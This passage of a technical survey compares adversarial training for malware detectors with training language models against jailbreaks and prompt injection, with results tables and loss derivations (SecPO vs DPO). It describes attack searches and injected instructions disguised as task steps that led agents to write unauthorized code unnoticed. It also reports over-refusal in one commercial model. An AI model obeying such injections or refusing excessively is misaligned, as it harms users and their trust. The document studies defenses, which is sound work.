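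Training on displacement attacks that enlarged the file by at most 1% protected the detector against 5% enlargements about as well as training on the larger edits did. But when training on appended bytes included the larger edits, the share of unaltered malware that the detector caught, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, fell from 96% to 17%, and attacks succeeded more often than before.

### Carry-over, and files that no longer run

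A follow-up, *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* (Lucas, Lin and colleagues, 2024), compared the most robust detector from each kind of training. The table gives attack success rates in percent, with displacement and appending limited to 5% of the file size. It also gives the percentage of unaltered malware caught at a 0.1% false-positive rate and the estimated computing time.

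| Training | Replacement | Displacement | Appended bytes | Unaltered malware caught | Days of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 26 | 99 | 95 | 96 | – |
| Replacement | 7 | 88 | 94 | 96 | 341 |
| Displacement | 13 | 11 | 71 | 93 | 117 |
| Appended bytes | 19 | 80 | 50 | 87 | 6 |
| All three | 13 | 21 | 33 | 91 | 173 |
| GreedyBlock | 10 | 16 | 17 | 96 | 11 |

Training on displacement attacks halved the success of replacement attacks and gave some protection against appended bytes. Training on replacement attacks did little against displacement or appending. The 2023 paper suggests this difference arises because displacement rearranges code, as replacement does, and also inserts bytes chosen to mislead the detector, as appending does. On Android, Bostani and colleagues similarly attributed the carry-over of protection between attacks to overlap in the features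 those attacks change.

GreedyBlock doesn't require the altered program to still run. It picks the one to five blocks of bytes that most affect the detector's classification and changes them in up to ten gradient steps against the current model. Because it doesn't have to analyze or preserve the code, it can make new edits throughout training with a small fraction of the computation that displacement needs.

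Generating new attacks during training can't fully explain GreedyBlock's success. An earlier version, Greedy, also made new edits during training but scattered them through the file, and displacement attacks still succeeded 79% of the time. GreedyBlock training also switches off random parts of the network and its input, which discourages the detector from relying on a few bytes. The result in the table is for the most robust of 375 detectors with different settings. That detector was selected using the same attacks shown in the table, so the result probably overstates how well a typical run would do.

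### Stored and new synonym attacks

Ivgi and Berant (2021), in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, compared training text classifiers on stored attacks with training them on new ones. In offline training, they attacked a finished model once, added one altered version of each text to the data and trained a new model. In online training, they attacked the current model at every step, and the altered texts made up half of each batch.

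The attacks could replace up to 10% of a text's words with synonyms that passed checks on grammar and meaning. One attack was TextFooler, which Dyrmishi and colleagues also used. The other was a best-first search, which keeps a list of partly altered texts and always continues from the one where the model assigns the correct label the lowest probability. Unlike greedy search, it can return to an earlier text when further changes stop lowering that probability.

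The table shows robust accuracy on film reviews (IMDB) and on yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ). Robust accuracy is the percentage of texts that a model labels correctly and still labels correctly under either attack. The last column compares training time on the film reviews with the time ordinary training takes.

| Training | Film reviews | Questions | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
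| Ordinary | 41.2 | 50.0 | 1× |
| 12 random versions of each text, stored | 60.1 | 63.0 | 11.5× |
| TextFooler, stored | 49.0 | 61.5 | 56.1× |
| TextFooler, new | 67.4 | 65.3 | 58.0× |
| Best-first search, stored | 54.3 | 62.3 | 60.0× |
| Best-first search, new | 78.9 | 68.7 | 270.7× |
| Worst of 1,000 random versions, new | 68.5 | 66.0 | 249.3× |

On film reviews, training on newly generated TextFooler attacks gave robust accuracy 18 points higher than training on stored ones, and took almost the same time. Newly generated best-first attacks gave 25 points more than stored ones but took more than four times as long. Accuracy on unaltered reviews did not suffer, and with new best-first attacks it rose from 93.4% to 94.2%.

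Training on new attacks also helped more against an attack not used in training. Training on stored TextFooler attacks raised accuracy under TextFooler from 70.2% to 77.5%, but accuracy under best-first search only from 49.9% to 52.5%. With new TextFooler attacks, accuracy was 84.2% under TextFooler and 69.7% under best-first search. Both attacks choose from the same synonyms, so the difference in accuracy between them comes from how they search.

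Online training's advantage may come partly from variety, since it makes another version of a review each time the review comes up, while offline training stores only one. Training on twelve stored random versions, made without running the model, protected the film-review classifier better than training on one stored version from either search. To isolate the effect of regenerating attacks as the model learns, an experiment would need to store as many attacks per review as online training generates.

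The benefit nearly disappeared when there were few possible edits. Ivgi and Berant also tested single sentences about films, which had about 28 allowed versions on average, while the film reviews had about $10^{64}$. On the single sentences, best-first search raised robust accuracy from 80.5% to 84.6% with stored attacks and to 85.3% with new ones. Twelve random versions raised it to 84.2%.

Random edits helped these classifiers far more than they helped the raw-byte detectors, probably because random synonyms sometimes fool a classifier. Trying up to 2,000 random versions of each review reduced the ordinary model's accuracy from 93.4% to 73.1%. Random bytes may seldom affect a detector enough for training on them to help much.

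### An early judgment on language models

In 2023, generating attacks while training a language model looked impractical. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) notes that a single attack string could take hours to find, even with several GPUs, whereas one gradient step can be enough to attack an image classifier. The paper concludes that large-scale adversarial training is "unappealing" for language models because the attacks and the training of large models together require so much computation.

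The researchers tried using a fixed set of harmful prompts written by people in place of attacks regenerated during training. They mixed these prompts into ordinary instruction data, as 20% of the training examples, and taught the model to refuse them. When they started from a model that already followed instructions, this training reduced compliance with plain harmful requests from 95% to 89%, and with requests carrying an optimized suffix only from 96% to 95%.

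They also tried training the model away from the harmful answers recorded with the prompts. The model began repeating words such as "cannot" in response to most instructions. With a smaller share of harmful prompts, it repeated a single token for almost every prompt. The cutoffs in CAT are meant to prevent this kind of damage.

This experiment provides little evidence about stored attacks in general, because its prompts contained no optimized suffixes. The computation needed to generate new attacks also soon became less of an obstacle. In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues compromised between stored and new attacks by training with a pool of suffixes that they improved by a few steps before each update.

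### A full search for every example

Chen and colleagues went further and ran a complete search against the current model for every training example. They started from Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defense against prompt injection that trains on fixed attacks. Each of its training examples contains a user's request and some data, with an instruction from another example planted in the data. The desired answer, $y^+$, is the original model's reply to the request without the planted instruction. The undesired answer, $y^-$, is its reply to the planted instruction.

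Meta-SecAlign puts the planted instruction into a fixed text template. Chen and colleagues instead used the best version from their 240-attempt search, even if it failed to fool the model. Training used each example once, in only about 75 updates of 256 examples each.

### A different reference for the loss

Chen and colleagues also changed the loss. Meta-SecAlign uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Let $x$ be the clean input, $x'$ the same input with the planted instruction, and $p_0$ the original model. The DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ and

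$$m=\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x')}{p_0(y^+\mid x')}-\log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x')}{p_0(y^-\mid x')}\right].$$

The margin $m$ grows as the trained model comes to favor the desired answer more than the original model did.

Under certain assumptions, minimizing this loss has the same solution as maximizing

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x')}\big[g(y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x')\,\|\,q\big),$$

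where $g$ is a reward for good answers and the KL divergence measures how far the trained model's answers have moved from a reference distribution $q$. In DPO, $q$ is $p_0(\cdot\mid x')$, the original model's answers to the attacked input. The penalty is there to preserve the model's usefulness, but the original model usually obeys planted instructions, so it also pulls the trained model back toward obeying them.

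A better reference would be an ideal model that answers an attacked input $x'$ as if the planted instruction were absent, and answers clean inputs as the original model does. Nobody has such a model, but its answers to $x'$ would follow $p_0(\cdot\mid x)$, the original model's distribution given the clean input $x$. A defender can compute this distribution during training because they planted the instruction and still have the clean input.

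The new loss follows by setting $q(y)=p_0(y\mid x)$. The distribution that maximizes the objective is

$$p^*(y\mid x')=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(y\mid x)\,e^{g(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$g(y)=\beta\log\frac{p^*(y\mid x')}{p_0(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z.$$

The term with $Z$ cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. Now assume that a judge prefers $y^+$ to $y^-$ with probability $\sigma(g(y^+)-g(y^-))$, which is called the Bradley–Terry model. Fitting $p_\theta$ to the judge's preferences by maximum likelihood then means minimizing

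$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x')}{p_0(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x')}{p_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

This is the SecPO loss. It differs from DPO only in that the original model reads the clean input $x$ instead of $x'$.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their data may not satisfy the Bradley–Terry assumption. Their labels are fixed, so $y^+$ is always preferred, and widening the margin always lowers the loss. The derivation therefore explains the choice of reference but does not guarantee that training ends at the ideal model.

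In practice, SecPO and DPO differ in how much each example counts. For a single example, both losses have gradients in the same direction, with size proportional to $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the margin. The SecPO margin equals the DPO margin minus $\beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ measures how far the planted instruction shifted the original model toward the undesired answer. With $\beta=0.1$, $\Delta=50$ and a DPO margin of 3, the DPO weight is $\sigma(-3)\approx0.05$, so the example has almost stopped affecting training. The SecPO margin is $3-5=-2$, which gives a weight of $\sigma(2)\approx0.88$. SecPO therefore keeps training on the injections that misled the original model most.

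In runs without the attack search, DPO lowered the log-probability of the undesired answers to about −400, and SecPO to about −700. A smaller $\beta$ would also stop DPO's weights from shrinking so early, so tuning might make up some of the difference. Chen and colleagues report no systematic test of such settings, and they attribute this to the amount of computation strong attacks require.

### Testing with other attacks

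Fixed attacks are a poor test of defenses like these. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) overcame twelve published defenses, including Meta-SecAlign, usually with success rates above 90%. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the twelve.

Chen and colleagues trained models against a version of PAIR and tested them on unseen examples with three other attacks. These were TAP, a genetic search that builds new injections from earlier successful ones, and PISmith, which uses reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker model against each defended model. TAP and the genetic search had up to 800 attempts per example, and PISmith had ten. An attack counted as a success only if a telltale word appeared in the answer and all nine calls to judge models agreed that the model had followed the planted instruction.

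| Model and training | Genetic search (%) | TAP (%) | PISmith (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed attacks, DPO | 89.1 | 84.6 | 95.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, new attacks, DPO | 29.2 | 31.9 | 23.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, new attacks, SecPO | 12.3 | 12.2 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, fixed attacks, DPO | 93.7 | 90.1 | 94.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, stored attacks from Llama, DPO | 60.9 | 46.5 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, stored attacks from Llama, SecPO | 13.3 | 12.5 | 1.8 |

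On Llama, the new attacks made the largest difference, and the new loss then more than halved what remained. Average scores on six tests of ordinary ability stayed between 47.1% and 47.5%. But with DPO, the new attacks lowered the model's AlpacaEval2 score from 24.0% to 19.4%. SecPO brought it back to 23.7%.

The training and test attacks are only partly separate. TAP extends PAIR, so robustness to TAP is weaker evidence of carry-over than robustness to PISmith. All three test attacks also use language models to write readable text. GCG works differently, and succeeded on 8.7% of examples after training with new attacks and DPO, and on 5.8% with SecPO.

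Chen and colleagues report no genetic-search result for SecPO trained on fixed attacks, so it is unclear how much of the improvement the new loss could achieve without search.

### Stored attacks on a larger model

The Qwen results complicate the case for making new attacks. Chen and colleagues saved the injections from the Llama run and trained Qwen, the larger model, on them without further search. With SecPO, Qwen ended up about as robust to the genetic search as Llama, although none of the training attacks had targeted it. Training Qwen took 56 GPU-hours, compared with 288 for Llama.

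With DPO, whether stored or new attacks worked better depended on the test. Training on stored attacks reduced the genetic search's success on Qwen by 33 percentage points, while training on new attacks reduced it on Llama by 60. Against PISmith, the reductions were 88 points with stored attacks and 72 with new ones. The two runs also differed in model size, number of updates and the parts of the network they trained, so we can't attribute the difference in results to the age of the attacks.

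Another experiment gives cleaner evidence that strength matters. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen twice with SecOPD, a separate training method in which a model learns from its own outputs. One run used SecOPD's original unoptimized injections and the other used the stored injections from Llama, while the rest of the data was the same. The stored injections reduced the genetic search's success rate from 86.7% to 34.4% and PISmith's from 9.0% to 0.4%. Neither set had been optimized against Qwen, so freshness can't explain the difference.

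The stored Llama injections also differ from Ivgi and Berant's offline attacks, which all targeted a single finished model. The injections came from searches against a series of models that became harder to fool during training, so they may cover a wider range of weaknesses. Injections in ordinary language may also work on many models, while a synonym that changes one classifier's verdict may not change another's.

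Training on new attacks doesn't guarantee good results either. ARLAS trains an attacker model by reinforcement learning to generate them. According to Chen and colleagues, its reported security gain on AgentDojo, a set of tasks for agents that use tools, was only about 1%, even against fixed attacks.

None of these experiments measures how much regenerating attacks improves a language model's robustness once the attacks are strong. The most direct test would be to retrain the original Llama model on its own stored injections and compare it with the model trained on them as they were generated. If the two were equally robust, developers could run one compute-intensive search and share the resulting attacks. Results from the text classifiers suggest that regenerating attacks would still help somewhat, at least when the stored set has only one attack per example.

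### Attacks that still succeed

The defended Qwen model also resisted attacks when used as an agent, although its training data contained no agent tasks. The genetic search succeeded in 8.8% of 80 AgentDojo cases, compared with 78.8% against the version trained on fixed attacks. The 8.8% represents only seven successes, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.6% to 17.2%. The protection extended to instructions written into images. An attack of this kind never succeeded against the defended model in up to 1,600 attempts per case, but it succeeded in 77% to 100% of cases against the version trained on fixed attacks.

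Chen and colleagues examined the seven successful AgentDojo attacks and 140 from DTaP, a larger set of agent tasks with fixed injections. Many presented an unauthorized action as a necessary step in the user's task. In one case, a user asked the agent to repair a programming environment, and a file in the project listed an unrelated piece of code as a requirement. The agent made the repair and also wrote the code. In 75 of the 140 DTaP cases, the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's, so a user who checked only the result might have noticed nothing wrong.

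The median cost of a successful attack on AgentDojo also rose, from $2.56 against the model trained on fixed attacks to $13.20 against the SecPO model, and the median number of attempts rose from 53 to 96. The higher figures come from only seven successful attacks, and even $13 is a small sum for an attacker with a valuable target.

More searching could add disguised steps like these to the training data, but it would help less when the right response is unclear. Chen and colleagues describe a false bug report that leads an agent to install a harmful package without containing an instruction to do so. An agent that ignored every bug report would be useless for maintaining software, and people can be deceived in the same way. Adversarial training needs a correct answer for each attacked input, and the defender may not be able to supply one in such cases.

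### What is known about commercial models

Outsiders know much less about how commercial developers train against prompt injection. Chen and colleagues write that production-scale methods remain proprietary, with only incomplete materials released. They could still test the resulting models, and the genetic search succeeded in 11.3% of the AgentDojo cases against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and in 90.0% against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Outsiders can't tell from these figures whether the difference comes from repeated attack and retraining, from other training or from safeguards around the model.

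Some of the apparent security of commercial models may come from refusing too much. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.0 followed 2.2% of the injections in DTaP, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5.5. But on AgentDyn, where an agent has to change its plans based on what it finds in harmless data, Opus completed 70.0% of tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 83.3%. Chen and colleagues found that excessive refusals accounted for much of Opus's lower score.

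## Where do the two problems differ?

Researchers can design malware detectors so that adding features to a file never helps the attacker, which means the inner maximization needs no search. Nobody can do this for free-form text, because adding a few words can change what the rest means. The two fields also differ in what an attack has to preserve and in how researchers decide whether it worked.

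### Detectors that additions can't fool

A detector is monotone if its score for "malicious" never falls when a feature changes from 0 to 1. Let $F(x)$ be the score, and write $x \le x'$ when $x'$ has every feature that $x$ has. The condition is then

$$x \le x' \;\Rightarrow\; F(x) \le F(x').$$

Under the addition-only rule, every $x'$ in $S(x)$ satisfies $x \le x'$, so no allowed version scores lower than the original file. The loss on a malicious file grows as its score falls, which means that

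$$\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', 1) = L(\theta, x, 1).$$

The attacker gains nothing by changing the file, so adversarial training becomes ordinary training with a constraint on the model. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows every parameter and adds thousands of features, but it covers only malware that the detector catches when the file is unmodified.

A linear detector or ReLU network is monotone if it has no negative weights. In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) used decision trees with an equivalent constraint. They also had to find features that an attacker can't easily change from 1 to 0, which left about 100,000 of the original 200,000.

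They redefined some features to make them fit. A trusted company's signature suggests that a program is harmless. An attacker can remove a signature but can't forge one, so the feature is 1 when the signature is missing. They also replaced the number of files a program opens with a set of yes-or-no features, such as "opened at least 32 files", because opening extra files is easy and opening fewer may break the program.

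### The price in accuracy

A monotone detector can't treat the presence of any feature as evidence that a file is harmless. If a benign program has all the features of some piece of malware, the program must score at least as high as the malware, so the detector can't flag the malware without also flagging the program.

Incer and colleagues compared a monotone detector with an ordinary one on 1.1 million Windows programs, always training on older scans and testing on newer ones. At a false-positive rate of about 1%, the monotone detector caught 61.9% of malware and the ordinary one caught 74.6%. The ordinary detector also used features that the monotone one left out, so the gap includes the effect of dropping them. If attackers can disguise more than about 17% of the malware that the ordinary detector would catch, the monotone detector catches more.

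Running both detectors and flagging a file if either one flags it recovers most of the lost detections. Incer and colleagues built such a pair, which caught 73% of malware at about the same false-positive rate. The monotone detector caught 56% of malware, and attackers can't hide those files by adding anything to them. The other 17 percentage points remained open to evasion.

The accuracy lost by making a detector monotone depends on the data. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) reports an average accuracy of 99% for monotone detectors on a small set of PDF files, compared with 99.9% for an ordinary neural network. The monotone detectors' false-positive rate was under 2%, compared with 0.07% for the network, so they could still raise many more false alarms.

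Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, reduced the cost for Android apps with a detector called MalSets. A text encoder, a model already trained on general text, turns the name of each feature into a vector. A small network $\phi$ then converts each vector into 200 numbers, none of them negative. For each of the 200 positions, the detector keeps only the largest value among the app's features $S$:

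$$F(S) = b + \sum_{j=1}^{200} w_j \max_{s \in S} \phi_j(s), \qquad w_j \ge 0.$$

Adding a feature can raise a maximum but never lower it, so the score can't fall. Only the weights $w_j$ need the constraint, and $\phi$ can still have negative weights inside it. The encoder also accepts names that did not exist when the detector was trained, which matters because a detector that uses more features is less likely to find all of a malicious app's features in some benign app. The researchers counted this problem in 32% of malware for a detector limited to 10,000 chosen features, and in 3% for one that uses every feature.

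The table compares F1 scores on unaltered apps over 30 months. The last column shows how often APG, the greedy attack that adds fragments of benign code, evaded the unconstrained detectors when it could add up to 100 fragments.

| Type of detector | F1, unconstrained | F1, monotone | APG success, unconstrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5 | 23.6 | 100 |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 100 |
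| Neural network (DeepDrebin) | 37.5 | 13.1 | 100 |
| Largest value per position (MalSets) | 48.1 | 38.4 | 96.5 |

None of the five attacks in the study evaded a monotone detector. The monotonicity constraint lowered MalSets' F1 score by a fifth, but MalSets still ended up slightly ahead of the ordinary neural network.

Retraining on attacks brought the unconstrained version of MalSets close to the monotone version in one test. Each month the detectors learned from 400 newly labeled apps, the ones they were least sure about, and APG had altered all the malware. The unconstrained version reached an F1 score of 36.7, and APG's success rate fell to 24.5%. In a second test, the attacker kept adding code until the detector was confident that the app was benign, so that it wouldn't be selected for labeling. The unconstrained version's F1 score then fell to 30.3. The monotone version scored 38.4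 in both tests.

### When the attacker can remove features

The guarantee no longer holds if an attacker can turn a 1 into a 0. Microsoft explains that an attacker must remove malicious features to evade a monotone model. Incer and colleagues consider this harder than adding features but not impossible, since a programmer can often find another way to do what an imported function does. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can remove or obfuscate features, but leave such attacks out of their tests.

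Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, showed how much the choice of features matters. They tested Windows malware detectors against eight attacks and measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random malicious file above a random benign one. With 40 hand-picked features that an attacker can't easily lower, monotone decision trees resisted all eight attacks, but their AUC was 76.2%, compared with 92.3% for unconstrained trees.

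They also tried EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features that includes byte frequencies. With these features, the monotone trees' AUC rose to 92.7%, but the trees resisted the attacks on only 73.5% of files, slightly fewer than unconstrained trees did. Adding bytes of one kind lowers the relative frequency of all the others, so an attacker can lower these frequencies just by adding content.

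Gimenez and colleagues also prove that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone detector on suitable features. This is less informative than it sounds, because the only feature can be the detector's own verdict (1 for "malicious", 0 for "benign"). If no permitted change turns "malicious" into "benign", then no permitted change can lower that feature.

The practical problem is finding useful features with this property. The ERDALT system is designed to learn them from examples of attacks. If an attacker can swap one function for an equivalent one, the count of either function can fall, but the sum of the two counts can't. ERDALT learns weighted sums of this kind. It had an AUC of 93.0% and resisted attacks on 96.0% of files. Adversarial training gave similar robustness, and it had a higher AUC when used with decision trees, so ERDALT's extra structure brought no clear benefit in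 this test.

### Why text has no comparable order

A suffix attack on a language model also only adds to the input. To get the same guarantee, the model would have to keep refusing a request it should refuse, whatever text was added. But later words can change the meaning of earlier ones, so added text often should change the answer. "How do I kill a child" is alarming, but adding "process in Linux?" makes it an ordinary programming question. Adding an unused import to a program doesn't change the rest of the program in this way.

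A developer could still build a filter that blocks a prompt whenever any opening part of it would be blocked on its own. No suffix could then unblock a prompt. But the filter would also block the question about Linux, and it wouldn't help against an attacker who rewords the request from the start. Rewording replaces tokens, and tokens have no natural order as 0 and 1 do.

### Bounds for fixed synonym lists

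Researchers have found a different kind of guarantee for text classifiers. A search finds an edit $\hat x$ whose loss may be below the true maximum. Interval bound propagation instead computes a number $U$ that is never below it:

$$L(\theta, \hat x, y) \;\le\; \max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y) \;\le\; U(\theta, x, y).$$

If $U$ is low enough to imply the correct label, no allowed edit can change that label, but when $U$ is high, the classifier may or may not be robust.

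Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, applied this method to attacks that may replace every word in a text with a similar one from a fixed list. Their film reviews had a median of $10^{31}$ allowed versions. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each word, collect the embeddings of the word and its substitutes, and record the lowest and highest value of each coordinate. These limits define a box that contains all the embeddings.
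2. Pass the limits through the network. If a unit computes $\sum_j a_j v_j$, and each $v_j$ lies between $\ell_j$ and $u_j$, the unit's highest possible value is $\sum_{a_j>0} a_j u_j + \sum_{a_j<0} a_j \ell_j$. Exchanging $u_j$ and $\ell_j$ gives the lowest.
3. Use the limits on the final outputs to calculate the highest possible loss, $U$.

The amount of computation doesn't grow with the number of combinations, so training can minimize a weighted average of the ordinary loss and $U$.

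The bound can be much too pessimistic. Suppose a one-word review has two allowed versions, with embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the classifier calls it positive when $v_1 + v_2 - 0.5$ is above 0. Both versions score 0.5, so the attacker can't change the verdict. But the box also contains (0, 0), which isn't the embedding of either word and scores −0.5, so the method can't certify the review. Training on $U$ helps by adjusting the embeddings and weights so that the boxes fit more tightly.

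The classifiers that Jia and colleagues trained in this way labeled 75% of film reviews correctly when an attacker chose the substitutions, compared with 8% for ordinary training and 35% for data augmentation. On a second task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, their classifiers again scored 75%, compared with 41% for ordinary training and 71% for data augmentation. Data augmentation may have come so close on this task because the attacker could change only one of the two sentences, which left far fewer versions to cover.

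Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, considered attackers who may make at most $\delta$ changes. A separate box for each word would be too generous, because it would let every word change at once. Let $x_0$ be the embeddings of the whole sentence and $p_m$ those of a version with a single change. The researchers multiply each single change by $\delta$, giving the points $v_m = x_0 + \delta(p_m - x_0)$. A sentence with $\delta$ changes in different places is then an average of $\delta$ of these points:

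$$x_0 + \sum_{m}(p_m - x_0) = \frac{1}{\delta}\sum_{m} v_m .$$

The region spanned by $x_0$ and the points $v_m$ therefore contains every allowed sentence, and the number of points grows only with the number of single changes. The researchers trained shallow networks to withstand up to three typos or synonyms, with little loss of accuracy on unaltered text. They note that the guarantee does not cover paraphrases and that extending such methods to large models is still an open problem.

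Some recent work still uses the same kind of allowed set. *S-GBT* (2026) takes each word's substitutes from its nearest neighbors in embedding space. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) studies whether guarantees against synonym substitution hold as the text grows longer. It covers seven kinds of film-review classifier, including Mamba, a newer design that processes text in sequence.

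These methods can't cover free rewriting, because a rewrite can change a sentence's length and word order, leaving no fixed list of substitutes for each position. Boxes wide enough to hold every token at every position would include harmless requests along with harmful ones, and a model could have a low bound over all of them only by refusing everything. A guarantee for a chatbot would also have to cover every harmful reply it could write, whereas a classifier has only a few labels.

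### What an edit has to preserve

An altered malicious file has to keep working. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) divide this requirement into two parts. The operating system must still recognize the file's type, and the file must keep the internal structure that its format demands. The file doesn't have to look natural, so a change of 1,000 bytes is as good as a change of 10 if the program still runs. Researchers can check that the file works by running it, without using the detector. They don't always do so, and Nasr and colleagues confirmed malicious behavior only for the files in their demonstration.

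A jailbreak prompt doesn't have to preserve any of the original wording, as long as it draws out the forbidden content. The target model has to produce that content itself, whereas malware carries its harmful code with it and does the same damage whatever detector it has passed. A prompt can therefore get past the refusal and still fail because the model misinterpreted the request or lacked the knowledge to answer it.

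The two problems also differ in their training labels. Altered malware that still runs is still malware, so its correct label is known, but a rewritten request may have become harmless. If a rewriter turns a question about making explosives into one about the history of mining, training the model to refuse it teaches the model to refuse harmless questions. Methods that train on rewritten requests need to check that each one is still harmful, because mistakes could make the model refuse too often.

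In a prompt injection, the correct response can depend entirely on where an instruction came from. Chen and colleagues examined 481 agent tasks in which the planted instruction closely resembled the user's own request. In one, the user asked for a medical diagnosis, and the planted text asked for a plausible but wrong one. These attacks succeeded 55.1% of the time against a Qwen model trained on fixed attacks and 12.3% of the time against the same model trained with SecPO on optimized attacks. Malware detectors don't have this problem, because the attacker supplies the whole file and no part of it deserves more trust than the rest.

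### Errors in judging success

Malware researchers can read a detector's verdict directly, but they are less certain whether a program is actually malicious, because the labels usually come from other detectors. Incer and colleagues counted a program as malicious if at least four antivirus products flagged it, while Herzog and colleagues required only two. Wrong labels distort a detector's measured accuracy, but they don't affect whether an edit changed its verdict.

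For language models, simple rules for judging the answer can give the wrong result. Chen and colleagues looked for telltale words from a benchmark whose official rule checks only whether the word's letters appear in sequence, so if the word is "cat", an answer containing "indicate" counts as a success. When the researchers read 1,024 outputs themselves, they found that this rule had wrongly counted 67 of them (6.5%) as successes.

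A judge's false alarms matter more when an attacker can try many times. Suppose the judge wrongly reports success once in every 1,000 failed attempts, and the errors are independent. An attacker with 800 attempts per example would then seem to succeed on 55% of examples even if every attempt had failed. The same errors would also harm training, because the search would keep edits that don't work.

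The stricter rule, which uses nine judge calls, made no errors on the 1,024 outputs. The audit found no real successes that it missed, although such a strict rule might be expected to miss some. False alarms must also have been rare, because Chen and colleagues, who used this rule, report success rates of about 12% after up to 800 attempts.

### Gmail's file classifier

Nasr and colleagues studied an attack on Magika, a neural network that helps Gmail choose a malware scanner for each attachment. The scanners specialize in particular file types, such as PDFs, so an attacker who makes Magika mistake one file type for another can avoid the right scanner without having to fool it. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file. Google had published the version Gmail was using, so the researchers could calculate its gradients.

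Researchers adapted GCG, the suffix search designed for language models, to change bytes that a file format doesn't constrain. Changing 13 bytes fooled Magika 90% of the time across seven common formats. With Gmail's permission, they also got a malicious PDF delivered to their own account. To do so, they also bypassed other checks in a way that could make the file harder for some recipients to open.

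The researchers then tried adversarial training on a private version of Magika, using files with up to 5, 10 or 15 altered bytes. Accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 97% with 10 bytes and to below 90% with 15, a serious loss for a service that handles so many files. Attacks that changed more bytes than the training had allowed still succeeded almost every time.

This was a limited test of adversarial training because the altered files came from attacks on the fixed public model, not on the model being trained. Nasr and colleagues didn't pursue the method further, partly because an attacker could train a similar model and practice attacks on it.

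Keeping the model secret worked better, but only after some refinement. When the researchers made 10-byte attacks against one copy of Magika and tested them on another copy with different random starting values, the attacks succeeded 35% of the time instead of 90%. An attacker could regain most of the lost success by training several copies and looking for edits that fooled them all.

Google's eventual defense uses one round of AES, a standard encryption method, to scramble the bytes with a secret key before the classifier reads them. Even an attacker who trained 512 substitute models needed to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Scrambling takes less than a microsecond per file.

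This defense makes damaging edits harder to find but doesn't remove them. An attacker with the key and the model's parameters could still succeed, and so could one who tested enough files on the real system. Secrecy probably protects language models less, because searches such as PAIR need only the model's replies, which any user can see. The scrambling may not suit language models either. Nasr and colleagues suspect that it lowers accuracy so little because file types differ so much, and that it could lower it more on tasks with subtler patterns.

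### Does broad pretraining help robustness carry over?

Language models are pretrained to predict large amounts of general text, whereas most malware detectors learn only from labeled programs. A pretrained model may already represent different wordings of a request similarly, so learning to resist one wording also helps it resist others. A detector that treats each feature as an unrelated yes-or-no entry lacks this advantage.

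The best evidence for this idea is that the Qwen model trained with SecPO resisted injections in agent tasks, although it wasn't trained on any agent tasks. When a task contained at least two planted instructions, attacks succeeded in 4 of 123 cases, compared with 41 for the version trained on fixed attacks. Pretraining may have made this wider protection possible, but it wasn't enough without strong attacks in training, since both versions started from the same pretrained model.

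Herzog and colleagues made a more direct comparison on malware. In a version of their detector without the monotone constraint, they replaced the yes-or-no features with the pretrained text encoder, keeping the same 10,000 features. All five attacks became less successful. The success rate of AdvDroidZero, which uses only the detector's outputs, fell from 76.2% to 32.4%, although the 76.2% figure varied widely between training runs. APG, which has full knowledge of the detector, still succeeded 97.1% of the time, down from 99.5%. The experiment shows that pretraining can make a detector somewhat harder to attack. It doesn't show that pretraining helps robustness carry over, because these detectors had no adversarial training.

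Other results are evidence against a large effect from pretraining. R2D2 started from a pretrained model and still gave little protection against TAP's rewritten requests. Howe and colleagues' classifiers were also built from language models, and they lost their robustness when the adversarial tokens moved to the start of the text. Most of the Android detectors trained against REPLICANT also resisted APG, although they had no pretraining on general text.

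Pretraining therefore seems to help a model apply what it has learned to new tasks and wordings, but little evidence suggests that it makes up for training against weak attacks. Comparisons between the two fields can't isolate the effect of pretraining, because the fields also differ in model size, task and the edits attackers are allowed to make. Researchers could isolate it better by training Herzog and colleagues' two detectors, one with the text encoder and one without, against the same attack and then testing both against several others.
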